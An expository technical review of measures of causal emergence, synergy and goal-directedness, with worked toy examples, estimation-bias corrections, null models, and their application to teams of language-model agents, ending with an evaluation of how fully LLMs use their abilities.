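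Hoel, in *a primer on causal emergence*, replies that matching the weights would make causal claims absurd. To measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, we would have to weight "up" and "down" by the number of atomic arrangements that realize each position. Researchers testing a medical treatment randomize the treatment, not the patients' molecules. The 2016 paper adds that natural inputs may happen to be evenly spread over the group-level states.

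The light-switch argument is a good reason to weight A and B equally when studying them, but it doesn't justify subtracting one experiment's result from another's and calling the difference a property of the system. Hoel's own analogy to a noisy channel supports this objection. A channel's capacity is the most information that any choice of weights can send through it, and Hoel accepts that coarse-graining can't exceed this limit. The four-state chain has a capacity of 1 bit, which the detailed description also reaches with the right weights.

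Hoel does accept another criticism as fair, namely that nobody has proved EI to be the best or only suitable measure of causation.

In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, Dewhurst (2020) questions whether a higher EI would show new causal power, even if the comparison were sound. Intervening on a group variable always means intervening on the group's parts. For example, nobody can make a team of agents "more cautious" without changing some agent's instructions, memory or inputs. Dewhurst concludes that Hoel has found a useful way to choose informative descriptions, which pick out what Dennett calls real patterns. On this view, the emergence is explanatory, since only the description has changed.

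### Sufficiency, necessity and Causal Emergence 2.0

One possible defence of Hoel's approach is that other measures of causation give the same result. Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, compared a dozen measures from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. They found that these measures combine the same two quantities, for a cause c and an effect e:

Sufficiency = P(e | c)

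Necessity = 1 − P(e | some other cause than c)

In the four-state chain, the transition from state 1 to state 2 has a sufficiency of ⅓. If the experimenter sets one of the other three states instead, state 2 follows with probability 2/9, so the necessity is 7/9. For the transition from A to A, sufficiency and necessity are both 1.

Comolatti and Hoel tested the measures on a system with 16 states in two groups of eight, which always jumps from one group to the other. They varied the noise and overlap in the detailed transitions, and tried three ways of weighting the interventions. Every measure showed causal emergence in some cases. However, the dozen measures were built from the same ingredients, and some turned out to be identical, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent measures would be. The test system also favoured emergence, because its group-level behaviour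 was perfectly predictable by design.

They acknowledge that giving every possibility equal weight can count too many things as causes. Suppose a friend forgets to water your plant and it dies. The plant would have lived if your friend had watered it, but also if the Queen of England had, so equal weights make her just as much a cause. If the analyst instead weights states by how often they occur, a system that has settled into one state would show no causation, because the other states would get no weight.

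Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, revised the theory to rely less on equal weights and to describe more than one level. The main version of the new score uses determinism and *specificity*, which is 1 minus degeneracy:

Score = determinism + specificity − 1 = EI / log₂ n

The last step holds when all states have equal weight, a weighting Hoel still recommends. The score ranges from 0 to 1. Hoel also offers a version that uses average sufficiency and necessity instead.

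The analyst then merges states step by step, from the detailed description to a coarse one, and credits each level with the increase in the score it brings. In the four-state chain, the score starts at 0.406. Merging states 1 and 2 raises it to 0.579, and adding state 3 to the merged group raises it to 1. The two gains are 0.174 and 0.421, or 29% and 71% of the total increase.

*Emergent complexity* is the entropy of these shares, here 0.87 bits. It is zero if one step brings the entire gain and highest if all steps contribute equally. The chain's value is above zero only because the path merges one state at a time, which spreads the gain over two steps. States 1, 2 and 3 are interchangeable, and the chain has no distinctive middle level.

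Comparisons between similar systems are more informative. *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026), the published version of the theory, compares two eight-state systems that each reduce to two groups of four. The first has no intermediate structure, and its emergent complexity is 1.67 bits. In the second, one state in each group behaves differently from the rest, and emergent complexity is 2.56 bits. The preprint gave 2.07 bits for the second system, so it ranks higher in both versions.

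Hoel also reports that the new score can rise even when the coarse weights follow from the detailed ones, as Aaronson demanded. This only partly answers Aaronson, because the information about the next state can't increase when the weights match. Any rise in the main version of the score therefore comes from dividing by a smaller log₂ n. In the four-state chain with weights of ¼, both descriptions give 0.811 bits, but the score doubles from 0.406 to 0.811 because the divisor falls from 2 to 1. The increase usefully shows that the coarse description contains less irrelevant detail, but it doesn't show that the coarse states have more influence on what happens next.

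A single path can miss other levels. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) therefore consider every way to group the states. They count a grouping's contribution only as the amount by which it beats the best finer grouping beneath it. In a five-state example with one starting state, two states that form a cycle and two end states, only five of the 52 possible groupings made a positive contribution. The largest came from the grouping that separated the starting state, the cycle and the end states.

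Jansma and Hoel also built systems in which only one coarse-grained level contributes. The states form a ring, and the system stays put with probability 0.2 or moves to the next state with probability 0.8. Merging part of the ring brings no improvement, but merging all of it gives a single state that always leads to itself. One such system had 877 possible groupings, only one of which was emergent.

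### Results for the toy pairs

In the table, the detailed state consists of both agents' bits. The table adds a "persistent and random" pair, in which the first agent repeats its bit with probability 0.9 and the second flips a fair coin every round.

| Pair | Description | EI | 2.0 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Both bits | 0.531 | 0.266 |
| Parity | Parity | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Independent | Both bits | 1.062 | 0.531 |
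| Independent | Sum | 0.782 | 0.493 |
| Independent | Parity | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| Persistent and random | Both bits | 0.531 | 0.266 |
| Persistent and random | First agent's bit | 0.531 | 0.531 |

EI shows no emergence in the parity pair, although the pair's only pattern belongs to the two agents together. This follows from a result that Hoel cites in the 2016 paper. If the transition probabilities out of every state are the same set in a different order, and the same is true of the probabilities into every state, weighting the states equally already reaches the channel's capacity, so no coarse-graining can raise EI. The 2.0 score rises from 0.266 to 0.531, but only because the number of states falls from four to two.

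Neither version detects emergence in the independent pair. No way of merging its four states raises EI or brings the 2.0 score above 0.531. This is an advantage over Ψ, which was positive for the same pair's sum and parity.

The persistent and random pair reveals a more serious weakness. Its agents are independent of each other, but its results are identical to those of the parity pair because the two systems have the same table of transition probabilities once we relabel the states. Both versions of the theory use only that table and ignore which agent posts which bit. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that such a table doesn't uniquely specify a system's elements or mechanisms. A gain in the 2.0 score can therefore mean that the agents form a pattern together, or that one of them is noise and can be ignored.

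The copying pair can't be scored from its definition at all. Its agents always match, so its log contains only the states 00 and 11, but EI also requires the experimenter to set 01 and 10. At least three rules for what happens next would produce the same log:

| Rule after the experimenter sets the bits | EI | 2.0 score |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents repeat the first agent's bit, or both post its opposite with probability 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.266 |
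| As above if the bits match, but a mismatch leads to 00 or 11 at random | 0.266 | 0.133 |
| Each agent repeats its own bit, or both flip together with probability 0.1 | 1.531 | 0.766 |

Hoel's theory allows the analyst to leave the mismatched states out of the model, which would make the EI and the score both 0.531. But only those states would show whether the first agent leads the second or each follows its own memory.

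### Dividing the effect among the agents

To tell the parity pair from the persistent and random pair, a measure has to consider the agents separately. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, do this by extending the flexibility calculation to any number of agents, again set independently:

Synergy = EI(all agents → target) − sum of EI(each agent → target)

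When the target is both next bits, the parity pair has 0.531 bits of synergy. The independent pair has none, and neither has the persistent and random pair, because the first agent accounts for its entire effect. The copying pair has 0, 0.028 or 0.469 bits, depending on which of the three rules in the table applies. The method can therefore locate an effect if the analyst knows the rule.

This synergy is never negative in discrete systems, and computing it for ten agents takes only eleven EI values, whereas a full partial information decomposition has an enormous number of parts. Yang and colleagues justify the simplification by arguing that independent sources can't be redundant, but that depends on how redundancy is defined. For the two reviewers who vote independently, MMI and BROJA both gave some redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. The new method gives no redundancy and only 0.189 bits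 of synergy, the lowest possible value. Yang and colleagues avoid the dispute over definitions by adopting one answer to it, although the subtraction is well defined whatever we call the result.

Yang and colleagues tested the measure on six simulated networks of eight binary nodes. A fully connected network whose nodes only copied one another had very low synergy. The network with the most synergy was built from parity rules and had no separate modules. Dense communication between agents is therefore not enough for a high score.

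Coarse-graining can also make synergy disappear. In a network of six nodes, merging three pairs whose members acted together produced a simple cycle of three group-level nodes with an EI of 3 bits. There was no synergy between these nodes, because merging had hidden the joint effects inside the new nodes.

### Intervening on running language-model agents

To compute EI for a real team, an experimenter would need to save the team's state, change it, run the next step many times and restore the original. The state would have to include everything that affects the next step, such as the agents' contexts and memories, shared files and unfinished tool calls. Jansma and Hoel assume that the present state fully determines the probabilities of the next one, with no hidden common causes. That assumption fails if the experimenter changes an agent's last message but leaves an old plan in its memory.

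The next obstacle is the number of states. Ten agents that each post one bit have 1,024 joint states, so running each state 100 times would take 102,400 rounds. If the agents chose from a list of realistic messages instead, there would be far more states, and many would be strange, such as one agent announcing that the work is finished while another reports that it never started. The agents' reactions to such contradictions would count as much towards EI as their reactions to normal situations.

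Local interventions are more practical. Comolatti and Hoel describe weighting only the states close to the actual one, such as those that differ from it by at most one bit. For ten agents with one bit each, that reduces 1,024 states to 11. In the parity pair, starting from 00, the experimenter would set 00, 01 and 10 equally often. These settings carry 0.479 bits of information about the next state, close enough to the full 0.531 to detect the pattern. But the result applies only near the starting state, and a team may behave differently once several agents have changed state.

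Another option is to intervene on a model of the team. Yang and colleagues propose training a neural network to predict a system's next state and then setting the network's inputs at random. They applied this to air-quality data, where nobody can set the pollution at every monitoring station. For AI agents, the network would be least reliable in situations that are rare or absent in the log, and those are the situations the intervention adds. For example, a network trained on the copying pair's log would have to extrapolate to predict what follows a mismatch.

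An experimenter who has already chosen a group variable can run a smaller test. In the parity pair, one coin flip would decide whether the two posts match, and a second would decide which matching or mismatched pair to use. The first flip carries 0.531 bits about whether the agents match next time, and the second carries none. If the second flip did carry information, the group variable would be leaving out something that affects its future. Causal abstraction turns a similar check into a formal condition on models. With language-model agents, the second flip would choose between messages that put the team in the same group-level state, such as two ways of telling it that a proof has failed.

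## Telling a real effect from estimation error

The scores for the toy pairs came from known probabilities. A real log contains only counts, and an analyst who treats observed frequencies as the true probabilities tends to find information where there is none.

Suppose two agents flip separate coins for 50 rounds. Each of the four combinations should occur about 12.5 times, but the actual counts will be uneven. Mutual information can't go below zero, so chance deviations in either direction raise the estimate instead of canceling out. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) reports 5,000 simulations of a system whose true mutual information was zero, in which the average estimate was positive.

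### The size of the bias

Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in O-Information Estimation*, give the standard approximation for entropy. A variable with K possible values, observed N times, looks less uncertain than it is by about (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits, because rare values turn up too seldom or not at all. Mutual information is the entropy of the source plus that of the target minus their joint entropy. The joint entropy has the most possible values and the largest shortfall, and we subtract it, so the result is too high:

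bias ≈ (source states − 1) × (target states − 1) / (2N ln 2)

For 50 rounds, the denominator is 69.3.

| Estimated from 50 rounds | Source states | Target states | Approximate bias in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent about a binary group variable | 2 | 2 | 0.014 |
| Three agents about a binary group variable | 8 | 2 | 0.101 |
| Two agents about their joint next state | 4 | 4 | 0.130 |
| The same two agents with three bins each | 9 | 9 | 0.923 |

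The last figure is only a rough guide, because 50 observations can't cover 81 combinations. Still, an analyst who estimates nearly one bit of information from such a table should suspect that all of it is noise.

Most of this error is in the synergy estimate. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, found that redundancy is much less biased because it depends on each source's separate relation to the target, not on the full joint table. For pairs of neurons from three experiments with mice and a monkey, the error in uncorrected synergy was about 60%, 200% and 800% of the corrected value, while redundancy hardly changed. In the first experiment, with about 140 trials per session, synergy was higher than redundancy before correction and lower afterward.

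The same bias lowers Ψ. With ten agents and a binary group variable, the first term is 0.014 bits too high, but so is each of the ten terms subtracted from it. The score is therefore about 0.13 bits too low, enough to hide a modest real effect. The bias raises whole-minus-sum Φ instead. For two binary agents, Φ is too high by 0.130 − 2 × 0.014 ≈ 0.10 bits.

Record length can also differ between groups. If teams stop when they solve their task, successful teams have shorter logs. For two agents' joint next state, the formula gives 0.65 bits of bias at 10 rounds and 0.13 at 50, so bias alone could make successful teams look more interdependent. In the number-guessing experiment from *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), groups stopped once they hit the target, so Riedl repeated some tests on only the first 10 or 15 rounds of every group.

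### Corrections and where they fail

Using fewer bins is the simplest remedy, and Riedl used two. But binning can erase an effect, as it did when the parity pair's sum lost most of its predictive value, and Riedl notes that two bins can also create threshold artefacts that inflate synergy. Lorenz and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the number of samples, N, should exceed 4 × S × R × R for their corrections to work well, where S is the number of target states and R the number of states per source. Predicting the joint next state of two agents from their current states therefore requires more than 64 rounds with two bins per agent, or more than 324 with three.

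The Miller–Madow correction adds (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) to each entropy estimate. It assumes every possible outcome has occurred many times, and the analyst must decide which outcomes are possible. In the copying pair, only 00 and 11 can occur, so the actual bias at 50 rounds is 0.014 bits. An analyst who counts all four states subtracts 0.130 bits and gets about 0.415 instead of 0.531. Counting only the states in the log gives the right correction here, but undercorrects when some possible states are absent by chance.

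Jeffreys smoothing adds half an observation to every cell of the table so that no probability is zero, but this can create false synergy. The table of current and next states for two binary agents has 16 cells, so the method adds eight imaginary observations to 50 real ones. If the copying pair's log contains the expected 45 repeats and five flips, the smoothed table gives 0.514 bits of joint information but only 0.413 for each agent. MMI then gives 0.101 bits of synergy for a pair that has none, because the imaginary observations include mismatches that never happened.

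Riedl and Rosas recommend the Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek (NSB) estimator, among others, for synergistic disclosure. Smoothing by a single fixed amount builds in a strong assumption about the entropy, so NSB averages over many amounts, weighted so that all entropies are about equally plausible before seeing the data. It often works better on sparse tables, but it still requires the number of possible states and assumes that the observations are independent.

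For numerical data, a Gaussian estimator needs only variances and covariances, which an analyst can estimate from far fewer observations. But it detects only linear relationships. In the parity pair, every covariance between the current and next bits is zero, so a Gaussian estimator gives zero bits however long the log is. Nearest-neighbour estimators can detect curved relationships by measuring how close each observation is to the ones most like it. They work poorly with many variables, with tied values such as whole-number guesses, and with slowly changing series, where the closest observations are often the adjacent rounds.

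Lorenz and colleagues tested two further corrections for discrete data. One recalculates the score on halves and quarters of the data and extrapolates to an infinitely long record. The other shuffles the target so that the sources carry no information about it, then subtracts whatever score remains. With enough data, the first tends to leave the estimate slightly too high and the second slightly too low. The two therefore give a rough range for the true value, and a weighted combination of them did best.

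Their data also allowed a useful check. Brain activity recorded before an image appeared can't contain information about the image, yet the uncorrected method found some, and the corrections removed it. A team's log may allow a similar check if it includes work the agents did before they could read one another's messages.

### What each null model preserves and destroys

A corrected score may be accurate and still not show coordination. For example, the independent pair's Ψ and MMI synergy would stay positive even with unlimited data. Comparing a score with a null model can reveal this problem if the null model removes the supposed effect and keeps everything else that might produce the score.

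| Null model | Preserves | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle identities within each round | The set of posts in each round, and so the total | Who posted what, including each agent's habits |
| Shift agents' series in time by different amounts | Each agent's own pattern over time | The timing between agents, and any shared trend |
| Shuffle blocks of rounds, moving all agents together | Which posts occurred together, and the order inside a block | The order of the blocks, for single agents as well as the group |
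| Simulate agents that do not coordinate | The task, the feedback and an assumed strategy | Coordination, and any habits the simulation leaves out |

A time shift deals with the independent pair. The analyst moves the second agent's series by, say, 20 rounds, wraps the end around to the beginning, recomputes the sum and scores the new pair. In a long record the results are as follows, in bits:

| Pair | Ψ of the sum | Ψ after the shift | MMI synergy | MMI synergy after the shift |
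|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Copying | −0.531 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Independent | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.531 | 0.531 |

The independent pair scores the same after the shift, because its agents had no shared timing for the shift to disrupt. The parity pair's score drops to zero. The copying pair scores far below its null, which is evidence that its agents are connected, but a test for high scores alone would miss it.

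Shuffling identities instead tests whether it matters which agent does what. Swapping the parity pair's two posts at random within each round leaves Ψ at 0.531, so the real effect doesn't stand out from the shuffled data. The independent pair's MMI synergy falls from 0.531 to 0.425 because the swaps disrupt each agent's tendency to repeat itself, so an analyst would be wrong to interpret the difference as coordination.

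Block shuffling has a similar flaw. Blocks of two rounds preserve about half of the original transitions, and the independent pair's Ψ falls from 0.160 to about 0.050, so the unrelated agents' Ψ exceeds its null value by 0.11 bits. Riedl's main text describes time shifts that preserve each agent's dynamics, but the appendix describes permuting blocks of rounds jointly across agents. Only the time shifts would show that the independent pair's Ψ is spurious. Riedl also removes each agent's linear time trend in some tests, but an agent without a trend can still tend to repeat itself.

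As a separate check, Riedl simulates agents that each perform a plain binary search, guessing lower after "too high" and higher after "too low", without considering the others. Groups of these agents swing between too high and too low and generally solve the task only when the target is divisible by the group size. Unlike the shuffles, this baseline keeps the feedback. However, identical deterministic agents all make the same guess, so language models could differ from them just by being random. I would prefer a baseline in which real model agents each respond to feedback recorded from a different group.

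### Persistence, common causes and repeated tests

Persistence also makes a log less informative than one of the same length with independent rounds. In the independent pair, a match or mismatch between the two bits carries over to the next round with probability 0.82, so chance matches come in runs. Fifty rounds therefore limit chance agreement only about as well as 11 independent rounds would. This raises the bias in the mutual information between the agents' posts in the same round from 0.014 to roughly 0.07 bits, but the Miller–Madow correction still subtracts only 0.014.

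A time shift takes this into account, but a short log has few usable shifts. If a shift must be at least ten rounds in either direction to exceed the agents' memory, a 50-round log of two agents allows 31 shifts. Even if the real score is higher than all 31 shifted scores, the p-value can't be lower than 1/32, or about 0.03.

Time shifts don't control well for the effect of a shared prompt. In the number-guessing experiment, the prompts told every agent to start in the middle of the range, so all the agents would begin near 25 without any coordination. Shifting their series misaligns these first guesses, which makes the original alignment look meaningful. An analyst can preserve the prompt's effect by building artificial teams from agents in different runs and keeping the round numbers aligned.

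Feedback is harder, because it lets the group's total actually influence each agent. Suppose three agents each post a bit and then learn which bit was in the majority. In the next round, each posts the opposite of that majority bit with probability 0.6, ignoring everything else. With the majority as the group variable, Ψ is 0.013 bits, and it falls to about zero after a time shift. The effect is real, but this simple rule in each agent is enough to produce it. A test of whether the agents adapt to one another therefore needs a null that keeps the feedback.

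Testing all 45 pairs of ten agents separately raises the chance of a false positive, just as trying many group variables does. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, requires a p-value of 0.0011, which takes at least 899 shuffles to reach. Riedl avoids the problem by taking the median over all pairs and testing once per group. He then combines the p-values from hundreds of groups with Fisher's method.

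Combining groups is a good way to detect a weak effect that most of them share, but it also detects any weak error they share. On one of Riedl's tests, only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, yet the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶. Both can be true if most groups scored slightly above their nulls. But a null that failed to preserve persistence could produce the same pattern, and running more groups would only make the p-value smaller.

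### Comparing conditions

Suppose an experimenter raises the temperature setting, which makes a model's choices more random, and the team's synergy falls. The agents may be combining information differently, or there may simply be less information to combine. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, show how easily an analyst could confuse the two. In their example, two correlated, normally distributed sources contribute equally to a target, and only the amount of noise changes. Under MMI, their settings give these values:

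| Noise variance | Total information | Synergy | Redundancy | Synergy as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 1.124 | 0.876 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.101 | 0.027 | 0.074 | 26% |

The system switches from mostly synergy to mostly redundancy even though the sources combine in the same way throughout. Dividing by the total doesn't fix this, because synergy and redundancy don't grow in proportion to it.

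Liardi and colleagues instead generate many random systems with the same total information as the real one, and report what fraction of them have less synergy than it does. They tried this on brain recordings of people who had taken LSD, ketamine or psilocybin. Raw synergy and total information both fell under all three drugs, but synergy rose relative to random systems with the same total. The method also made two definitions of synergy agree better about the drugs' effects. Correlations between the two ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 with the new method, compared with −0.44 to 0.22 after dividing synergy by total information.

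The result depends on which random systems the analyst generates, and Liardi and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic ones could mislead. Still, their example is a reason to be wary of dividing synergy by total information when comparing conditions, which is one option in Riedl and Rosas's guidelines. Riedl and Rosas also recommend giving each condition its own matched null, which is safer.

### A checking procedure

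Riedl and Rosas's reporting guidelines cover most of the problems above. For a team's log, they lead to a procedure like this:

1. Run the whole analysis on invented data with known answers, using the same number of rounds and bins as the real log. Riedl and Rosas recommend four cases: COPY, XOR, AND and UNQ. UNQ is the earlier example in which the target is a list of two independent coin flips. It should show no synergy, but MMI gives 1 bit. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) reports the same 1-bit error for another measure. None of these cases has any memory, so it is worth adding the independent pair.
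2. Repeat the analysis with a second redundancy measure from a different family, one that is "able to disagree with the first". For MMI or I_min, BROJA is a suitable partner.
3. Repeat it with a second time step. The parity pair's 0.531 bits at one round should fall to 0.320 at two. If an effect appears at only one delay, the analyst should look for a reason, such as agents taking turns.
4. State what the null model preserves and destroys, and report the total information beside the score. Riedl and Rosas warn that a positive Ψ may reflect only the group variable if the agents' separate terms are close to zero. That is true of the independent pair's parity but not of the parity pair's, so the analyst needs a time shift to tell them apart.
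5. Report the numbers of runs, rounds, possible states and shuffles, along with the estimator, the software version and an estimate of how many independent observations the log is worth. Riedl and Rosas ask analysts to mark any item they can't answer as unanswered instead of leaving it out.

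## Scoring how far the group pursues a goal

Even if a team's log passes all of these checks, the team may not have a goal. To score goal pursuit, an analyst treats the team as a single decision-maker, combining the agents' actions in a round into one joint action and everything they observed into one joint observation.

The analyst can then apply maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which MacDermott and colleagues use to compare a goal's predictions with chance. MEG applies to any set of decisions, but a single mouse is the easiest example to follow.

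### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The candidate goal gives a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

If we predicted that the mouse would always go to the cheese, its first mistake would be infinitely surprising. MacDermott and colleagues therefore allow for every level of competence. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For each average utility that the mouse could achieve, they take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. These *maximum entropy policies* assume nothing about the mouse except its goal and how well it does at it. For a single choice, they have the form

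P_β(action) = exp(β × expected utility of the action) / (sum of the same term over all actions)

When β is zero, the choice is random. As β grows, the best action becomes almost certain. MEG uses whichever β predicts the real behaviour best:

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln P_β(action taken) − ln(1/number of actions)]

For a system that makes several decisions, the formula sums the terms in brackets. The best β for the mouse is ln 2, because 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability of its actions is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.500, while random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.693. MEG is therefore 0.193 nats, or 0.278 bits. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.693 nats, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

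MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utilities, adding a constant to them or reversing their sign doesn't change the score. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time therefore also scores 0.193, although they mention that an analyst could give such cases a minus sign. The score is zero for random behaviour and for any goal the system can't affect. Its maximum is the sum of ln(number of actions) over all decisions, so a longer task or a wider choice of actions allows a higher score.

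If the goal is unknown, the analyst chooses a target variable, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and takes the highest score over all goals that depend on it. In larger problems, a neural network can represent the goal, but training may miss the highest-scoring goal, so the result is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

Another theorem implies that if a coding team can affect a company's revenue only through the state of the code, the team's unknown-goal score for the code is at least as high as its score for revenue. An analyst can therefore find evidence of a distant goal by measuring an intermediate one, without waiting for the distant outcome. But a high score for the code doesn't show that the code is the team's ultimate goal.

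MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in a small simulated grid, where an agent walks to a goal area while wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. They enlarged the goal area from one square to four and scored the optimal policy each time, in nats:

| Squares in the goal area | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

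They say the known-goal score drops because more policies succeed when the goal is easier, so success is weaker evidence of pursuing it. The slight rise at four squares doesn't fit this explanation. The unknown-goal score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicts its path better. With one square, the unknown-goal version should have scored at least as high as the known-goal version. It probably fell short because the search missed the best goal.

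When 10% of the agent's moves were random, the known-goal score fell sharply, to 2.4, while the unknown-goal score was still 26.1. A likely reason is that maximum entropy policies rarely make serious mistakes, whereas random moves are just as common beside a cliff as elsewhere. If so, one faulty agent that occasionally deletes files could give a team of ten a low score, even if the other nine work steadily towards the goal.

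### Two mice that have never met

With two mice in separate boxes, each has its own cheese and goes to it 80% of the time, and neither can affect the other. We can treat them as one decision-maker with four joint actions and a utility equal to the sum of theirs. Because the utilities add, the joint policy is the product of two single-mouse policies, and the best β is still ln 2. The average log probability is −1.001, compared with ln ¼ = −1.386 for random guessing, so the joint score is 0.385 nats.

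That is exactly twice one mouse's score. Ten such mice would together score 1.93 nats. A high group score can therefore come entirely from individuals that pursue their own goals without interacting.

Compare these strangers with a pair of lookouts, who take turns eating and watching for a cat. In 80% of rounds, exactly one of them goes to the cheese, each equally often. Both go in 10% of rounds and neither goes in the other 10%. Each lookout on its own goes to the cheese half the time and so scores zero for wanting cheese. The table scores both pairs against four possible group goals, in nats:

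| Candidate group goal | Strangers | Lookouts |
|---|---|---|
| As much cheese as possible in total | 0.385 | 0 |
| Both mice get cheese | 0.337 | 0.072 (avoiding it) |
| At least one mouse gets cheese | 0.164 | 0.072 |
| Exactly one mouse gets cheese | 0.066 (avoiding it) | 0.193 |

Even with the most favourable goal, the lookouts score half as much as the strangers, although only the lookouts coordinate. Dividing by the maximum score doesn't help, because the maximum is 1.386 for both pairs. To tell the pairs apart, an analyst has to compare the one-agent model with a model of two separate agents.

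Larger groups also have too many joint actions. Ten agents with ten possible actions each have ten billion. The strangers were easy to score because their goal was a sum of separate goals, but a goal that requires coordination can't be split this way. If the agents act in turn, the analyst can instead predict each action from the ones before it, which means choosing among ten actions ten times rather than among ten billion once. The analyst still has to estimate how useful each action is given what the rest of the team will do, probably by simulating the team. MEG requires such simulations anyway, since MacDermott and colleagues note that observational data alone isn't enough to compute it.

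### Agents or devices

A goal may beat random guessing and still predict worse than a simple rule. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, therefore compare two kinds of description. A "device" follows a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, while an "agent" chooses actions that serve a goal. They give the two kinds equal prior probability and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

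Each probability on the right is an average over many possible agents or devices. They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four balloons. The devices choose a move based on the last move and whatever is in front of them. The agents head for one of the balloons but sometimes make mistakes. The table gives the surprise of each path in nats, so the lower number indicates the better description:

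| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changes target midway | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.9 nats gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The path that changes target is also classified as an agent, but only because Orseau and colleagues allowed goals to change in that case. With fixed goals, its surprise as an agent was 92.1, so it would have been classified as a device. Allowing goals to change would also matter for a team that finishes one subtask and moves on to the next.

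The random path has a 92% probability of being a device even though neither description fits it well, because the two probabilities must add up to 100%. The surprises are therefore worth reporting too.

To use this method on a group, the analyst would need to consider devices made of many simple parts, such as the binary-search agents in Riedl's simulated baseline. Otherwise, a group of simple reactors might count as an agent only because the analyst hadn't considered the right device. The analyst would also need to add a third option, a collection of separate agents. Without it, the two strangers would probably count as one agent that wants as much cheese as possible.

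### Inferring the goals of a swarm

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain recorded behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems* (Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues, 2016) applies it to swarms of identical members that each observe only their surroundings. Because the members are identical, they can all have the same reward, which reduces the problem to finding one individual's goal. The method starts with a candidate reward, trains a simulated swarm on it, compares its behaviour with the recordings and adjusts the reward.

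They tested this on 200 simulated particles that each turn towards the average heading of their neighbours. The method found a reward for being aligned with nearby particles, and a swarm trained on it nearly reproduced the original movement. It also worked on a grid of 10,000 atoms, each of which adopts the majority state of its 24 neighbours.

A reward that concerns only each particle's neighbours was enough to reproduce the particle swarm's behaviour. Yet observers could easily attribute to the whole swarm the goal of moving in one direction, and it might well score highly for that goal. The local reward is also only a description, because the particle model has no "true" reward, as Šošić and colleagues point out. They also warn that some systems may have a central controller that local rewards can't reproduce.

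Other researchers have assigned a reward to the whole group. *Show me what you want* (2023) mentions earlier work that used inverse reinforcement learning to develop one controller for several traffic lights. A group reward makes sense when the members cooperate, but according to *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2022), inferring a "societal" reward, the average over the population, can give biased results when they don't.

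*Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level* (Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi, 2026) assumes neither case. It uses noisy observations of behaviour to estimate a parameter that runs from pure self-interest to full cooperation. Such an estimate would be useful for a team of AI agents, although a fully cooperative group could still be many agents rather than one.

These last two methods belong to mean-field theory, which also lets the analyst avoid modelling every joint action. As *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains, each member responds to the population's overall behaviour instead of to every other member. The analyst can then model one typical member and the population's average. This works better for a thousand copies of one model doing similar work than for a team of ten specialists.

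### Separating effort from ability

A team may fail because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it isn't able to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

Score = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

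The researchers estimate a model's full ability from subtasks. In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. In a separate test, the model estimates the height of just one block. The researchers add errors like those from this test to the true heights, pick the two blocks that seem tallest and record the height of the resulting tower. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulation predicts 16.8 cm, and the model's real towers average 16.2 cm. The model's score is its actual gain over random towers divided by the predicted gain, which is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring ability allows.

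Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The tasks included dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, building them despite distractions, and doing all of this without knowing the heights in advance. Most models didn't fully use their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. The models' ranking was similar across tasks, which suggests the score captures a fairly general tendency. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

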